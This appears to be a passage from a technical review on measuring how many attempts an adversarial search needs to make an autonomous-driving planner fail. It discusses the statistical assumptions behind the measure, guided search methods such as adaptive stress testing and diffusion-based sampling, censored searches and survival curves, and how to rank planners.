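There may be no fixed distribution of attacks. Littlewood and colleagues point out that attackers sometimes have to invent attacks nobody has thought of. An attack the tester left out of the distribution has probability zero in the model, however easy it is to carry out. They also note that the attacker and the owner would assign different probabilities to the same breach, since the attacker knows what the next attack will be but not how the system will respond, while the owner may know how the system will respond but not what the next attack will be.

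**The runs must be independent.** Suppose a tester runs drives in batches of ten and gives every drive in a batch the same disturbance and the same random seed, the number that fixes a simulator's random choices. All ten drives then end the same way. With $p = 0.001$, reaching the first failure takes 9,991 drives on average instead of 1,000, although the planner is no safer.

Adversaries also make their attempts dependent on one another when they avoid repeating themselves. This is sensible in a deterministic simulator, where trying each of the 91 gaps once, in random order, finds a single dangerous gap after 46 attempts on average, about half as many as drawing with repeats. But if outcomes are random and the dangerous gap causes a crash only half the time, an adversary who never retries a gap has a 50% chance of missing it for good.

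Littlewood and colleagues explain that, in reliability engineering, the time to failure still roughly follows the simple formula when successive inputs depend weakly on each other or differ in how likely they are to cause a failure, as long as there is no trend over time. They doubt that attacks are free of such a trend.

**The planner must stay the same across attempts.** Suppose developers update the planner after 500 attempts and reduce $p$ from 0.001 to 0.0001. The chance of getting through 1,000 attempts without a failure rises from 37% to 58%, but 58% describes neither version of the planner. The same problem arises if a protection learns from attacks, or if the manufacturer notices an attack and blocks it.

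The formulas also describe only the first failure. Littlewood and colleagues observe that attackers who have found a weakness may be able to exploit it many more times with little extra effort. For example, an attacker might need 1,000 attempts to cause the first crash but only one more to cause the second, if nobody has fixed the planner.

**The noise model.** Uesato and colleagues separate what the tester sets, $\mathbf{x}$, from randomness that the tester can neither see nor control. The measured robustness can depend heavily on what counts as randomness. Suppose that braking at 12 metres causes a crash only if the vehicle's sensor also misjudges the distance, which happens 5% of the time. The best-informed adversary needs 20 attempts on average if the sensor error is left to chance, but only one if the adversary can choose the error too. Warner and colleagues' search chooses the perception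 error at every moment of the drive. This is reasonable for finding weaknesses, but few attackers on the road could do it.

Errors that persist are another difficulty. Warner and colleagues score a sequence of errors by adding the log-probabilities of the individual errors, which treats them as independent from one moment to the next. Under that assumption, the chance that ten consecutive errors all exceed two standard deviations in the same direction is less than one in $10^{16}$. If a real sensor tends to keep the same error for ten steps, the chance is about 2.3%. A search using the first figure would rule out a sequence that happens regularly with such a sensor.

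Some of the noise comes from the test equipment. Valle and colleagues list the timing of parallel processes and delays in messages between programs among the causes of flaky results. If a disturbance works 40% of the time because of such timing, the 40% partly reflects the computer that ran the test. Even repeatable results can depend on the simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports that the same lane-keeping system failed on a road in two simulators, Donkey and BeamNG, but passed on that road in a third, Udacity.

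**The adversary can see whether it succeeded.** Uesato and colleagues' adversary observes the outcome of every attempt and stops at the first failure. A collision is hard to miss, but an attacker might not notice that a car crossed a lane boundary or braked too late to be safe. If $p$ is 0.001 and the attacker notices only a quarter of the failures, the planner first fails after 1,000 attempts on average, but the attacker first notices a failure after an average of 4,000. The tester has to say which number is the search effort.

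When outcomes are random, one crash is not enough to identify a counterexample. If the threshold is an 80% chance of a crash, the attacker could repeat the disturbance and, after 14 crashes in a row, conclude with the usual 5% risk of error that it exceeds the threshold. $T$ counts only the attempts up to the first failure, so it excludes these repeats. It also excludes the further search needed if the disturbance that caused the first failure falls short of the threshold.

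One assumption is that the attacker keeps to **a fixed strategy**. Attackers rarely choose their attempts at random. Littlewood and colleagues expect them to try what they think is most likely to work first, so the chance of success per attempt falls as they run out of good ideas. Suppose an attacker has ten good ideas that each work with probability 0.1, then guesses at random with probability 0.001 of success per guess. About half of such attackers succeed within 7 attempts, but the mean number of attempts is about 355, because those whose good ideas all fail face a long search.

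Learning has the opposite effect. Suppose an attacker learns from each failed attempt, so that attempt $n$ succeeds with probability $n/10{,}000$. Half of such attackers would succeed by attempt 118. Anyone who assumed that the chance stayed at the first attempt's one in 10,000 would predict a mean of 10,000 attempts.

Littlewood and colleagues suggest that the two effects might roughly cancel, so the simple formula would be a fair approximation. They also suggest that the formula might describe the attacks a system's owner sees, even though it describes no individual attacker. If many people attack one after another and each gives up quickly, the owner sees a steady stream of short attacks with no overall trend. The formula fits less well if the attackers all start with the same ideas, because the thousandth person mostly repeats earlier attempts. They present these ideas as questions for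 experiment, and in 1995 Littlewood and colleagues followed up with two experiments on how to measure attackers' effort and reward.

### Mean, median or chance within a budget

Even when all six assumptions hold, nobody knows $p$ exactly. Littlewood and colleagues note that the simple formula applies only once the failure rate is given, and that a full answer must also describe the tester's beliefs about it. This uncertainty has a surprisingly large effect on the mean.

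Suppose a tester thinks $p$ is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.0001. The mean effort is 100 attempts in the first case and 10,000 in the second, so the tester should expect 5,050 on average. Taking the reciprocal of the average $p$, which is 0.00505, gives only 198. That figure would be right if each attempt faced a new planner that was equally likely to be easy or hard. An adversary who keeps attacking the same planner faces the same $p$ on every attempt, so the correct average is 5,050.

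Uesato and colleagues faced this choice when they compared 50 versions of their humanoid agent. To summarise a group of agents, they averaged the failure probabilities and then took the reciprocal. They describe the result as the expected number of experiments until failure if someone selects an agent at random from the group. That is correct if the person selects a new agent for every experiment. If they keep testing the same agent, the expected number is the average of the agents' individual expected numbers, which is usually larger.

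Uesato and colleagues assigned a failure probability of 1/160,000 to two of their agents that never failed in 160,000 experiments. This choice hardly affects the average failure probability across agents, but it could dominate the average of the mean number of experiments needed to see a failure. If one of 50 agents really fails once in ten million experiments, it alone adds 200,000 to that average.

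If there may be no failure to find, the mean is infinite. A 10% chance that the planner has no weakness within the adversary's reach is enough, since a tenth of all searches would then never end. Littlewood and colleagues think an attacker might well believe that even unlimited effort could fail. The mean can also be infinite when a failure certainly exists. A tester who considers every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 equally likely gets

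$$P(T > n) = \int_0^1 (1-p)^n \, dp = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

These probabilities add up to infinity, although the adversary has a 50% chance of succeeding on the first attempt.

The table compares what three different beliefs about a planner imply for a random search.

| What the tester believes about $p$ | Mean | Median | Chance within 100 attempts | Chance within 3,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
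| It is 0.001 | 1,000 | 693 | 10% | 95% |
| It is 0.01 or 0.0001, equally likely | 5,050 | 339 | 32% | 63% |
| It is 0.001, with a 10% chance that there is no failure | Infinite | 811 | 9% | 86% |

An adversary with 100 attempts is three times as likely to defeat a planner that fits the second row as one that fits the first, because the second planner may turn out to be an easy target. The mean makes the second planner look five times as hard to defeat. The median makes it look easier to defeat, but doesn't show that more than a third of searches would still be going after 3,000 attempts.

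The mean is useful for estimating cost when an adversary will pay for as many attempts as it takes. Most adversaries will give up at some point, and so will most testers. If $p$ is known and the adversary stops after at most $B$ attempts, the average number of attempts is

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^B}{p}$$

Suppose each attempt independently has probability $p = 0.001$ of success, and the adversary stops at its first success or after 1,000 attempts. It then makes 632 attempts on average and succeeds 63% of the time. Both numbers remain finite even when there may be no failure to find.

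The chance of success within a budget is the safest of these statistics to report. It is defined even if there is no failure to find, and a tester can estimate it by running many separate searches and stopping the unsuccessful ones at the same limit. It also corresponds to one of the two measures that Littlewood and colleagues proposed, the probability that a system resists an attack of a given effort. However, the choice of budget can reverse which planner looks more robust, as the first two rows of the table show. A tester can avoid relying on one choice by reporting the chance at several budgets, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts.

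## How much does the number depend on the search method?

With the same planner and simulator, a guided search can find a failure in a few attempts where random search needs thousands. The difference depends on the method, its settings, the driving situation, and whether the tester counts the simulations used to prepare the guided search. Those simulations can outnumber the attempts a random search would have needed.

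### Learning from weaker versions

Uesato and colleagues showed in 2018 how much the choice of search method can reduce the number of episodes needed to find a failure. In one test, a trained agent drove a simulated racing car on a track whose shape the adversary chose, and hitting a wall counted as a failure. They tested five agents, and for the median agent, random search needed 1,000 episodes on average to find a crash.

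To guide a search, a tester needs examples of tracks that cause crashes, but an agent that rarely crashes provides few. Uesato and colleagues took examples from the agent's training, when it crashed more often. They trained a small neural network on the last 150,000 training episodes to predict the probability of a crash from the track's shape and the stage of training. Their search draws 1,000 random tracks, uses the network to predict the crash probability for each, and runs the finished agent on the track with the highest one. If the agent doesn't crash, the search draws 1,000 new tracks and repeats. A prediction takes almost no computation compared with a simulated drive, so only the drives add noticeably to the search effort.

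The guided search needed an average of 5 episodes to find a crash for the median agent, and between 3 and 11 across all five agents. It cut the average time to a crash from 2.7 hours to 1.1 minutes. Including the five minutes spent training the network, it was still 27 times faster.

The result also depends on the number of candidate tracks. With 100 candidates per attempt, the median effort rose to 23 episodes, and with 10,000 it fell to 3. Uesato and colleagues chose 1,000 without tuning, to match a tester who has a fixed budget and wants to find a single failure.

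The search uses only the order of the network's predicted crash probabilities, so the probabilities themselves don't have to be right. If the finished agent crashes a hundred times less often than an earlier version on every track, the predictions may be a hundred times too high, but the most dangerous track still ranks first.

The method fails when the finished agent's crashes do not resemble the earlier ones. Suppose early versions crash mainly on sharp bends, and training fixes this but leaves a weakness on long, gentle curves. The network would then select sharp bends, where the agent is now safe, and the search could take longer than random search. A tester can limit this delay by alternating guided and random attempts, which at worst takes roughly twice as long as random search. Uesato and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard for estimating failure rates. The risk seems real for planners,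 because developers fix the failures they know about, and the remaining ones may well be different.

The figure of 5 episodes also depends on the adversary having the developer's training records. Uesato and colleagues already had those 150,000 episodes from training the agent. An outsider who had to simulate them would do much better with random search, which needs only 1,000 episodes.

### Two searches against a commercial truck planner

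The racing agent was a research system, and commercial planners are usually harder to defeat. In July 2026, Warner and colleagues reported two guided searches they had run with engineers from Torc Robotics against a commercial truck planner. In the test, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck on a highway. At every moment of the drive, the adversary adds an error to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position, but it cannot steer the vehicle.

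A noise model states how likely each error is. The errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and their standard deviations in metres grow with the distance to the other vehicle, $x$ along the road and $y$ to the side:

$$\sigma_x = 0.02x + 1, \qquad \sigma_y = 0.00625y + 0.2$$

For a vehicle straight ahead, the standard deviation of the sideways error is only 20 centimetres. Random search draws errors from the error distribution, and the two guided searches use it to favour likely errors.

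Adaptive stress testing (AST) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a high score. The method began in aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes how it found near-collisions when aircraft used a prototype of the ACAS X collision avoidance system, and how it contributed to the system's certification. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) adapted the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing.

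In the truck test, the program chooses an error $a$ at each moment and receives this score:

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the truck collides} \\ -\alpha - c\,d_{\min} & \text{if the drive ends without a collision} \\ \log p(a) & \text{at every other moment} \end{cases}$$

Here $d_{\min}$ is the shortest distance between the truck and another vehicle during the drive. Warner and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 5,000 and $c$ to 1,000, so a drive in which the truck misses by 3 metres loses 8,000 points at the end and one in which it misses by 2 metres loses 7,000. The program can therefore make progress before it has caused a collision. The term $\log p(a)$ makes a collision caused by likely errors score higher than one caused by unlikely errors.

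The other method, DiFS, comes from *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024). It trains a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, to produce whole sequences of errors. The tester first simulates drives with random sequences and records how close each drive came to a collision. The model learns to generate sequences for a requested distance from collision. The tester then requests shorter distances, simulates the results, retrains the model on the most dangerous sequences and repeats. Warner and colleagues retrained the model on the most dangerous 30%.

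The two methods have different aims. AST looks for the most likely failure and tends to settle on a single pattern. DiFS tries to reproduce the full range of failures, each as often as it would occur under the noise model. The results on the truck planner reflect this difference:

| | Random search | AST | DiFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training episodes | None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Evaluation episodes | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
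| Collision rate in evaluation | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Cloud cost per collision | No collisions | 2.3 cents | 52 cents |
| Average log-probability of the errors | Not applicable | −2,870 | −1,491 |

The costs assume a cloud computer at 1.20 dollars an hour and exclude training. At that price, the random search cost about 31 dollars and found nothing. AST's low cost per collision overstates its usefulness, because a search that has found one pattern can repeat it hundreds of times, and developers learn little from the repeats.

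AST's collisions also need much less likely errors. If the log-probabilities are natural logarithms, the gap of about 1,380 makes a typical DiFS sequence around $10^{599}$ times as likely as a typical AST one. That ratio shouldn't be taken literally, because the noise model treats successive errors as independent, but it is more believable that DiFS sequences are more likely. When Warner and colleagues reconstructed the typical AST patterns, they found that an error to the left was necessary for the collision, but AST had added needless errors to the right beforehand. The difference in likelihood hardly matters to an attacker who can feed the truck any position, but the DiFS failures are more relevant to engineers who want to know whether ordinary sensor noise could cause a crash.

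Some of the collisions may not have been the planner's fault. Nine of the DiFS evaluation drives ended in a collision. In four of them, the truck would have had to brake harder than its limit of 7 m/s², so Warner and colleagues classed these as unavoidable and blamed the planner for the other five. If only those five count, the mean effort after training rises from 33 episodes to 60. The classification is debatable because the required braking passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average, so the truck might have avoided some of the four by braking earlier. Warner and colleagues give no such breakdown for AST, so it is unclear how many of its collisions a better planner could have prevented.

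### Counting the preparation

The 94.6% comes from a search that had already been trained on the same planner for 1,000 episodes. Those episodes were simulated drives with chosen disturbances, so they should count as part of the search effort.

The search effort for this planner, counted in attempts up to the first collision, is at most 124 with AST, probably between 501 and 977 with DiFS, and more than 2,000 with random search. Warner and colleagues do not report which attempt produced the first collision, so these ranges are inferred from their totals. AST caused a collision in 87.7% of its 1,000 training episodes, so at most 123 episodes came before the first collision. DiFS caused a collision in 2.4% of its 1,000 training episodes, or 24, so its first came no later than attempt 977. It probably came after attempt 500, because the first 500 sequences were random and the separate random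 search caused no collisions in 2,000 attempts.

Even these figures exclude the tuning. Before the main runs, Warner and colleagues trained 15 configurations of AST for 300 episodes each, apparently on the same planner. The total was 4,500 episodes, more than four times as many as in the main training run.

The collision rate depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls how much the program changes its strategy at each update. AST caused collisions in 96% of episodes with a learning rate of 0.0003 or 0.0001, but in only 3% with 0.001 or 0.00005. A tester who tried only 0.00005, half of a rate that almost always worked, could easily have concluded that the planner was very robust.

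Chance may explain part of that jump, since Warner and colleagues give only one result per setting. Delecki and colleagues ran AST five times on a system that stops F-16 fighters from hitting the ground, changing only the random seed. The failure rate after training averaged 41%, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points. For the spread to be that wide, some runs must have caused a failure nearly every time and others almost never.

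The collision rate also exaggerates how much the learning rate affects search effort. A 3% rate over 300 episodes is still about nine collisions, whereas random search found none in 2,000 episodes. A poorly tuned search may find its first collision fairly early and then find few more.

DiFS probably had too little training on the truck planner. Delecki and colleagues ran between 50,000 and 100,000 simulations per problem, and in their two hardest problems about two thirds of the resulting sequences caused a failure. Warner and colleagues could run only 1,000 because their simulation environment limited the total running time. DiFS's 3.1% on the truck planner may therefore be due more to the small number of simulations than to any weakness in the method.

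Training in one situation can also help the adversary in others. Warner and colleagues moved the cut-in 5 metres closer or further away and reused the trained AST program unchanged. All 200 drives ended in a collision. A tester who counted only the attempts in the new situations would report an effort of 1, leaving out the program's 1,000 training episodes.

### When a guided search is worth the trouble

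Training a search takes about as much computation whether failures are common or rare, while random search needs more as failures become rarer. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) shows this difference using a simulated car that crosses a junction while another vehicle arrives from one of four directions. The disturbances are errors in the car's view of that vehicle. Wang and colleagues ran up to 707 million random simulations per direction, which took three weeks on a computing cluster. They then trained a diffusion model similar to DiFS and also tried the cross-entropy method, which fits a normal distribution to the most dangerous disturbances found so far, samples new ones from it, and repeats.

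The table converts their failure rates into the mean number of attempts per failure. The last column assumes 256 simulations per round of training, as in their published algorithm.

| Other vehicle comes from | Random search | Cross-entropy, after training | Diffusion model, after training | Simulations to train the diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 688,000 | No failures found | 5 | 1,500 |
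| West | 46,200 | 145 | 106 | 2,800 |
| East | 10,800 | 72 | 63 | 3,100 |
| North | 1,320 | 77 | 208 | 7,900 |

The car looks by far the most robust against a vehicle from the south when tested with random search, but the diffusion model makes it fail most easily from that direction. The cross-entropy method found no failures there, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the failures being too scattered for a normal distribution to describe. It did better than the diffusion model, however, when the other vehicle came from the north.

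Training the diffusion model took about six times as many simulations as random search needs to find a failure in the north, but less than 1% as many in the south. Which case applies depends on the failure rate, which a tester cannot know in advance. Running a small random search first would at least identify cases where failures are common enough to make training unnecessary.

### Collisions after the first

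Search effort measures only the work done up to the first failure, so two searches can get the same result even if one goes on to find many more kinds of failure.

*From Conflicts to Collisions* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Baidu's Apollo on a simulated straight road with two other cars, comparing a new search method with two existing ones, AV-Fuzzer and MOSAT. AV-Fuzzer uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps the scenarios that came closest to a collision, alters them slightly and tries again. Since the surviving scenarios all resemble each other, the search keeps producing the same type of collision. MOSAT works similarly but makes larger, coordinated changes to the other cars' manoeuvres.

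The new method works in two stages. It first searches for conflicts, which are cases where another car and the tested vehicle reach the same place within three seconds of each other. Conflicts are much more common than near-collisions and come in more varieties. After five rounds, the method takes the scenario with the most conflicts and spends five more rounds changing the speeds of the cars involved, so that they arrive at the same moment. These are the averages over three runs of 1,600 search steps each:

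| | Two-stage method | AV-Fuzzer | MOSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to the first collision | 12 | 13 | 7 |
| Total collisions | 310 | 302 | 266 |
| Types of collision | 11 | 5 | 9 |

The two-stage method and AV-Fuzzer found their first collision about equally quickly and found about the same number in total, but the two-stage method found more than twice as many types of collision. A developer who fixed everything AV-Fuzzer found could still have at least six types left. Part of the variety came from searching for conflicts first. Without that stage, the method found 7 types, and when random changes also replaced its targeted speed changes, it found 4.

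MOSAT's lead on the first collision may be luck. The two-stage method's three runs took 11, 16 and 8 steps, an average of about 12. If search lengths vary as much as they do in random search, an average of three runs with a true mean of 12 has a standard error of about 7, which is larger than the gap between the two-stage method's 12 and MOSAT's 7. On a full city map, the two-stage method's three runs took 11, 12 and 36 steps. Chen and colleagues compared these runs, which averaged 20 steps, with Legend, which averaged 11. Legend builds its scenarios from real accident reports, which an attacker could also use.

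The unit of effort also varies between studies. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, cite 20 simulations per failure for AV-Fuzzer, while Chen and colleagues measured 5 steps per collision for the same tool in their own set-up. Naziri and Stocco's method, Foresee, searches drives that ended safely for near misses, then reruns only the few seconds around each one with small changes, such as a different steering angle for the nearest vehicle. It found collisions 2.49 times as fast as a version that picked the moments at random. But each of its attempts is a short clip, so counting attempts would be a poor way to compare it with a method that simulates whole routes.

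Koren and colleagues avoided this problem by counting how many times each search advanced the simulator by one time step. This count does not depend on the computer or on how long an attempt lasts, but it leaves out the time needed for training and for choosing what to try.

### An upper limit on the best adversary's effort

For any search, including those above, the mean number of attempts is an upper limit on the mean for the best possible adversary with the same access as the tester, because that adversary could always copy the search. This assumes that both counts treat training in the same way.

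The limit applies to averages, because a single search can be short by luck. A censored search sets no upper limit. Random search probably needs many attempts against the truck planner, since 2,000 random drives produced no collision, but AST needed no more than 124.

A search gives an upper limit on the effort an adversary needs, and better searches can only lower that limit. A safety case needs a lower limit, a number of attempts that no adversary can get below, and running a search cannot provide one. When the measured effort is high, either the planner is robust or the search is weak, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

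Testers can still defend using the measure to compare planners. If they publish the search and apply it unchanged to every planner, a difference in effort reflects a difference in how well the planners resist that search. Koren and colleagues designed their simulator so that users can swap driving models, and for this reason they suggested AST as a possible benchmarking tool. Molina-Markham and colleagues add that testers should evaluate the strategy for choosing tests as well as the protection.

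Using the same search settings on every planner can make the comparison unfair, because the settings may suit one planner better than another. A learning rate of 0.0001 worked well against the truck planner, but it might be just outside the useful range for a different planner, which would then look robust only because the search had failed to learn. Testers could keep the tuning procedure fixed instead of the settings. For example, they might try the same 15 configurations on every planner for 300 episodes each, use the best one for each planner, and count all 4,500 episodes as effort. This takes more episodes, but it gives the search the same chance to adapt to each planner.

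Publishing the search also lets developers train their planners against it. A planner trained this way could drive safely through thousands of attempts by the published search but fail within ten attempts by a slightly different one. Testers could check for this by running a second search that the developers have not seen.

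## Can the measure tell which of two planners is more robust?

A company choosing between two planners only needs to know which one takes more attempts to defeat, not the exact number for each. Early comparisons show that even this is hard to establish.

### Two planners in a racing simulator

Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*, compared two planners in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. One was Olethros, a driver program that comes with the simulator and plans by predicting the results of its actions. The other had learned to drive by reinforcement learning. For each planner, they trained an adversarial car, also by reinforcement learning, to collide with it. In a later version of the paper, Behzadan and Munir added figures for damage. All the results are averages over 100 runs:

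| | Olethros | Learned planner |
|---|---|---|
| Training episodes until the adversary converged | 470 | 890 |
| Simulated time to collision | 22.44 seconds | 51.31 seconds |
| Adversary's best total score | 13,900 | 15,400 |
| Damage | 44.7% | 46.4% |

They conclude that the learned planner is more resilient than Olethros, because the adversary takes longer to hit it, but less robust, because the adversary scores higher against it. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they treat a shorter time to damage as a sign of weaker robustness, which would make Olethros the less robust planner.

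The score is a poor guide to how easily a planner fails. At each moment, the adversary gets 200 points if the simulator registers a collision and loses points for its distance from the other car, so a total of 13,900 takes at least 70 moments that count as collisions. A planner that is hard to hit the first time but can't get away afterwards could therefore give the adversary a high score.

The number of episodes to convergence comes closer to measuring search effort, but training converges only when the adversary's strategy stops improving, and the first collision may come much earlier. In Warner and colleagues' truck test, AST caused a collision within its first 124 training episodes but went on training for 1,000. An adversary can also converge on a strategy that never causes a collision. Behzadan and Munir don't say when the first collision occurred or what threshold they used for convergence.

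The time to collision doesn't measure how hard the adversary's search was, because it is measured in a single drive after the adversary has finished training. It may also reflect the car's speed, since a faster car is harder to catch.

### Choosing among fifty versions

Uesato and colleagues saved 50 versions of their simulated humanoid at regular intervals during training and wanted to pick the one that fell least often. Random testing could not rank most of them. After about 500,000 episodes, apparently shared among all the versions, 36 had never fallen, so a tester would have had to choose among them at random.

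Longer runs of 160,000 episodes each showed that most of the 36 did have weaknesses. All but two of the 50 versions fell at least once in these runs, which took 231 days of processor time.

Ties are common because falls are rare relative to the number of test episodes. Suppose one version falls once in 100,000 episodes and another once in 300,000. If each gets 10,000 random episodes, there is an 88% chance that neither falls, although the second is three times as reliable.

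Uesato and colleagues broke the ties with the same kind of network that guided their search for failures. They tested dangerous starting poses more often than usual and corrected for this, so a fall from a pose they tested ten times as often as usual counted as a tenth of a fall. The version they chose this way lasted more than three times as many episodes between falls as the version chosen by random testing. But this method ranks the versions by failure rate, and a different version might be the hardest to defeat for an adversary who can choose the starting pose.

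The versions did not become steadily more robust during training, and the last one was not the most robust. If the same is true of planners, developers can't assume that an update is at least as robust as the version it replaces.

### How a ranking can reverse

The ranking of two planners can reverse when the tester changes the search method. Suppose a test varies the gap at which a car ahead brakes, with 10,000 settings ordered from shortest to longest. Planner A fails at 100 settings scattered across the range, and planner B fails at 10 adjacent settings. Random search needs an average of 100 attempts to find a failure in A and 1,000 to find one in B, which makes B look ten times as robust.

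Suppose also that B's near misses get steadily closer as the setting approaches the 10 dangerous ones. A search can then try two neighbouring settings in the middle of the range and keep the half on the side of the closer miss. Ten rounds of this cut the 10,000 settings to about 10, so the search finds a failure after little more than 20 attempts. A has no such pattern, so the search does no better than guessing and still takes about 100 attempts, which makes A look about five times as robust as B.

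Both rankings are correct, but for different adversaries. Planner B is harder to defeat for an adversary who picks settings at random, and planner A is harder to defeat for one who can measure near misses.

Real driving systems show similar reversals between tests, although the published figures are failure rates rather than search effort. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares several versions of DiffusionDrive, including one trained on scenes aimed at its own weaknesses and another trained on adversarial scenes aimed at no particular planner. In a closed-loop test, where the car's decisions affect what happens next, the first collided in 19.2% of cases and the second in 38.8%. But the second had the lower collision rate in an adversarial replay, where the car's decisions have no effect.

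Some searches suit one system better than another because people have adapted them to that system. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition between falsification tools. One tool, ATheNA, can combine an automatic measure of how close a test came to a violation with a measure that engineers write by hand. Its team wrote a manual measure for each requirement by reverse-engineering the system under test. That makes sense for finding failures, but in a comparison of planners it could make the planner that the engineers understand best look the least robust.

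The test also has to be neither too easy nor too hard for the adversary. If the adversary succeeds almost immediately against every planner, search effort can't show which is more robust. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) tested several planners on scripted manoeuvres by another car. When that car cut in, one planner collided in 39.8% of cases and another in 17.0%. When it slowed down ahead, the planners' collision rates were all between 48% and 67%. An adversary drawing cut-in cases at random would need about 2.5 attempts on average to cause a collision with the first planner and 5.9 with the second. With slowing-down cases, it would need between 1.5 and 2.1 for any of the planners.

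### Searches that run out of budget

At the other extreme, many searches reach the tester's budget without finding a failure. In the competition that Khandait and colleagues describe, ATheNA was limited to 1,500 iterations and another tool, CRLFal, to 100 simulations. How testers treat these censored searches can completely change the result of a comparison.

Suppose a tester runs 20 searches against each of two planners, C and D, and stops every search at its first failure or after 500 attempts.

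| | Planner C | Planner D |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that found a failure | 12 | 5 |
| Attempts in those searches | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Attempts in censored searches | 4,000 | 7,500 |
| Total attempts | 6,000 | 8,500 |
| Mean effort, leaving out censored searches | 167 | 200 |
| Mean effort, counting all attempts | 500 | 1,700 |

If the tester leaves out the censored searches, the planners look almost equally robust, because no successful search can be longer than 500 attempts, however robust the planner is. If failures are very rare, the few that occur are about equally likely at any point in the search, so the successful searches average about 250 attempts. That average would be about the same for a planner that fails once in 10,000 attempts and one that fails once in a million.

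The last row of the table assumes that every attempt has the same probability $p$ of causing a failure. If the searches made $N$ attempts in total and $k$ of them ended in a failure, the probability of the observed results is

$$p^k(1-p)^{N-k}$$

This is highest when $p = k/N$, so the best estimate of the mean effort is $N/k$. For C that is 6,000/12, or 500 attempts, and for D it is 8,500/5, or 1,700.

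The figure for D may be unreliable because it extrapolates to searches more than three times as long as any the tester ran. In a search that learns from earlier attempts, the chance of failure per attempt might rise sharply after attempt 500, or fall to zero if the search gets stuck.

A survival curve avoids this extrapolation. It shows the share of searches that have found no failure after each number of attempts. After 500 attempts, that share is 40% for C and 75% for D. C's median effort is therefore below 500 attempts, while the tester can say only that D's is probably above 500.

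Drawing the curve is simple when every search has the same budget. If some searches stop early for other reasons, the tester can use the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method from medical and reliability statistics. *survAIval* (2023) describes its use with data from a driving simulator. *Too much information* (2022) applies it to programs that solve logic problems, where a researcher who stops a program early knows only that it would have needed longer. The estimated share of searches still going after $t$ attempts is

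$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{t_i \leq t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $t_i$ is an attempt at which at least one search found a failure, $d_i$ is the number of searches that found one at that attempt, and $n_i$ is the number of searches still running just before it.

Suppose one of 20 searches finds a failure at attempt 40, five stop at attempt 100 because a computer breaks down, and another finds a failure at attempt 150. The first failure lowers the curve to 19/20, or 95%. Only 14 searches are still running when the second failure occurs, so the curve drops to 95% × 13/14, or 88%. Leaving out the five interrupted searches would give 87%, and treating them as safe up to attempt 150 would give 90%.

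This method works only if the reason for stopping a search is unrelated to how close it was to finding a failure. A tester who abandons searches that look hopeless will make the planner look less robust than it is, because the remaining searches are the ones more likely to find a failure. Simulator crashes are also a problem if they happen mostly in violent encounters. The treatment of incomplete runs matters for ordinary benchmarks too. *World Models as Adversaries* counts scenarios that a planner fails to complete as zeros in its average, so a planner can't improve its score by failing to finish difficult scenarios.

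Two planners' survival curves can cross, in which case the ranking depends on the choice of budget. The curves give a single ranking only if one stays above the other over the whole range of budgets that matter.

### How many searches are enough?

One search per planner is not enough, because search lengths vary so much by luck. Suppose planner D really takes twice as many attempts to defeat as planner C on average, and each attempt has a constant chance of success. A single search against each would still put them in the wrong order a third of the time. If D took ten times as many, the order would be wrong about one time in eleven. (MITRE's researchers, who searched against only one of their two protections, could not have ranked the two by effort at all.)

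With repeated searches, the tester can give an interval for each mean. Under the constant-rate model, an approximate 95% interval is

$$\frac{N}{k}\,e^{-1.96/\sqrt{k}} \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{N}{k}\,e^{1.96/\sqrt{k}}$$

For the 20 searches per planner in the table, this gives about 280 to 880 attempts for C and 710 to 4,100 for D. D's interval is wider because only five of its searches found a failure. The two intervals overlap, but the same method also gives an interval for the ratio of D's attempts to C's, which is 1.2 to 9.7. The tester can therefore be fairly confident that D is more robust against this search, but not about how much more.

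Detecting a small difference between planners takes many attempts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference, a tester needs about 33 successful searches against each planner. If each successful search against the more robust planner takes 1,700 attempts on average, the tester needs about 56,000 attempts for that planner alone, which would take more than six years at MITRE's speed of one drive per hour.

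The repeats must also be independent. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) discusses a set of 52 scenarios of which only 4 were distinct. The other 48 differed from those only in objects that didn't affect how the car should drive. A tester who treated all 52 as independent would get intervals that were far too narrow.

*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* allows for this kind of dependence. It tests two learned planners, averages four runs of each scenario, and calculates intervals by resampling whole groups of related results. In one set of tests, where the car ahead brakes, the attacks raised the failure rate by 12 percentage points for one planner (95% interval 4 to 22) and 17 for the other (3 to 29), so the results don't show which planner the attacks affected more. The difference was clear in another set of 82 braking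 scenarios, where the failure rate rose by 43 points for one planner (32 to 52) and 20 for the other (11 to 29).

### Measuring distance instead of effort

If no search finds a failure in either planner, search effort can't rank them, but a measure based on distance sometimes can. *An NCAP-like Safety Indicator for Self-Driving Cars* (Cai Huang and Kurniawati, 2021) proposed one called the Safe-Kamikaze Distance, intended as a rating that buyers could use like those from NCAP, the safety programme for new cars.

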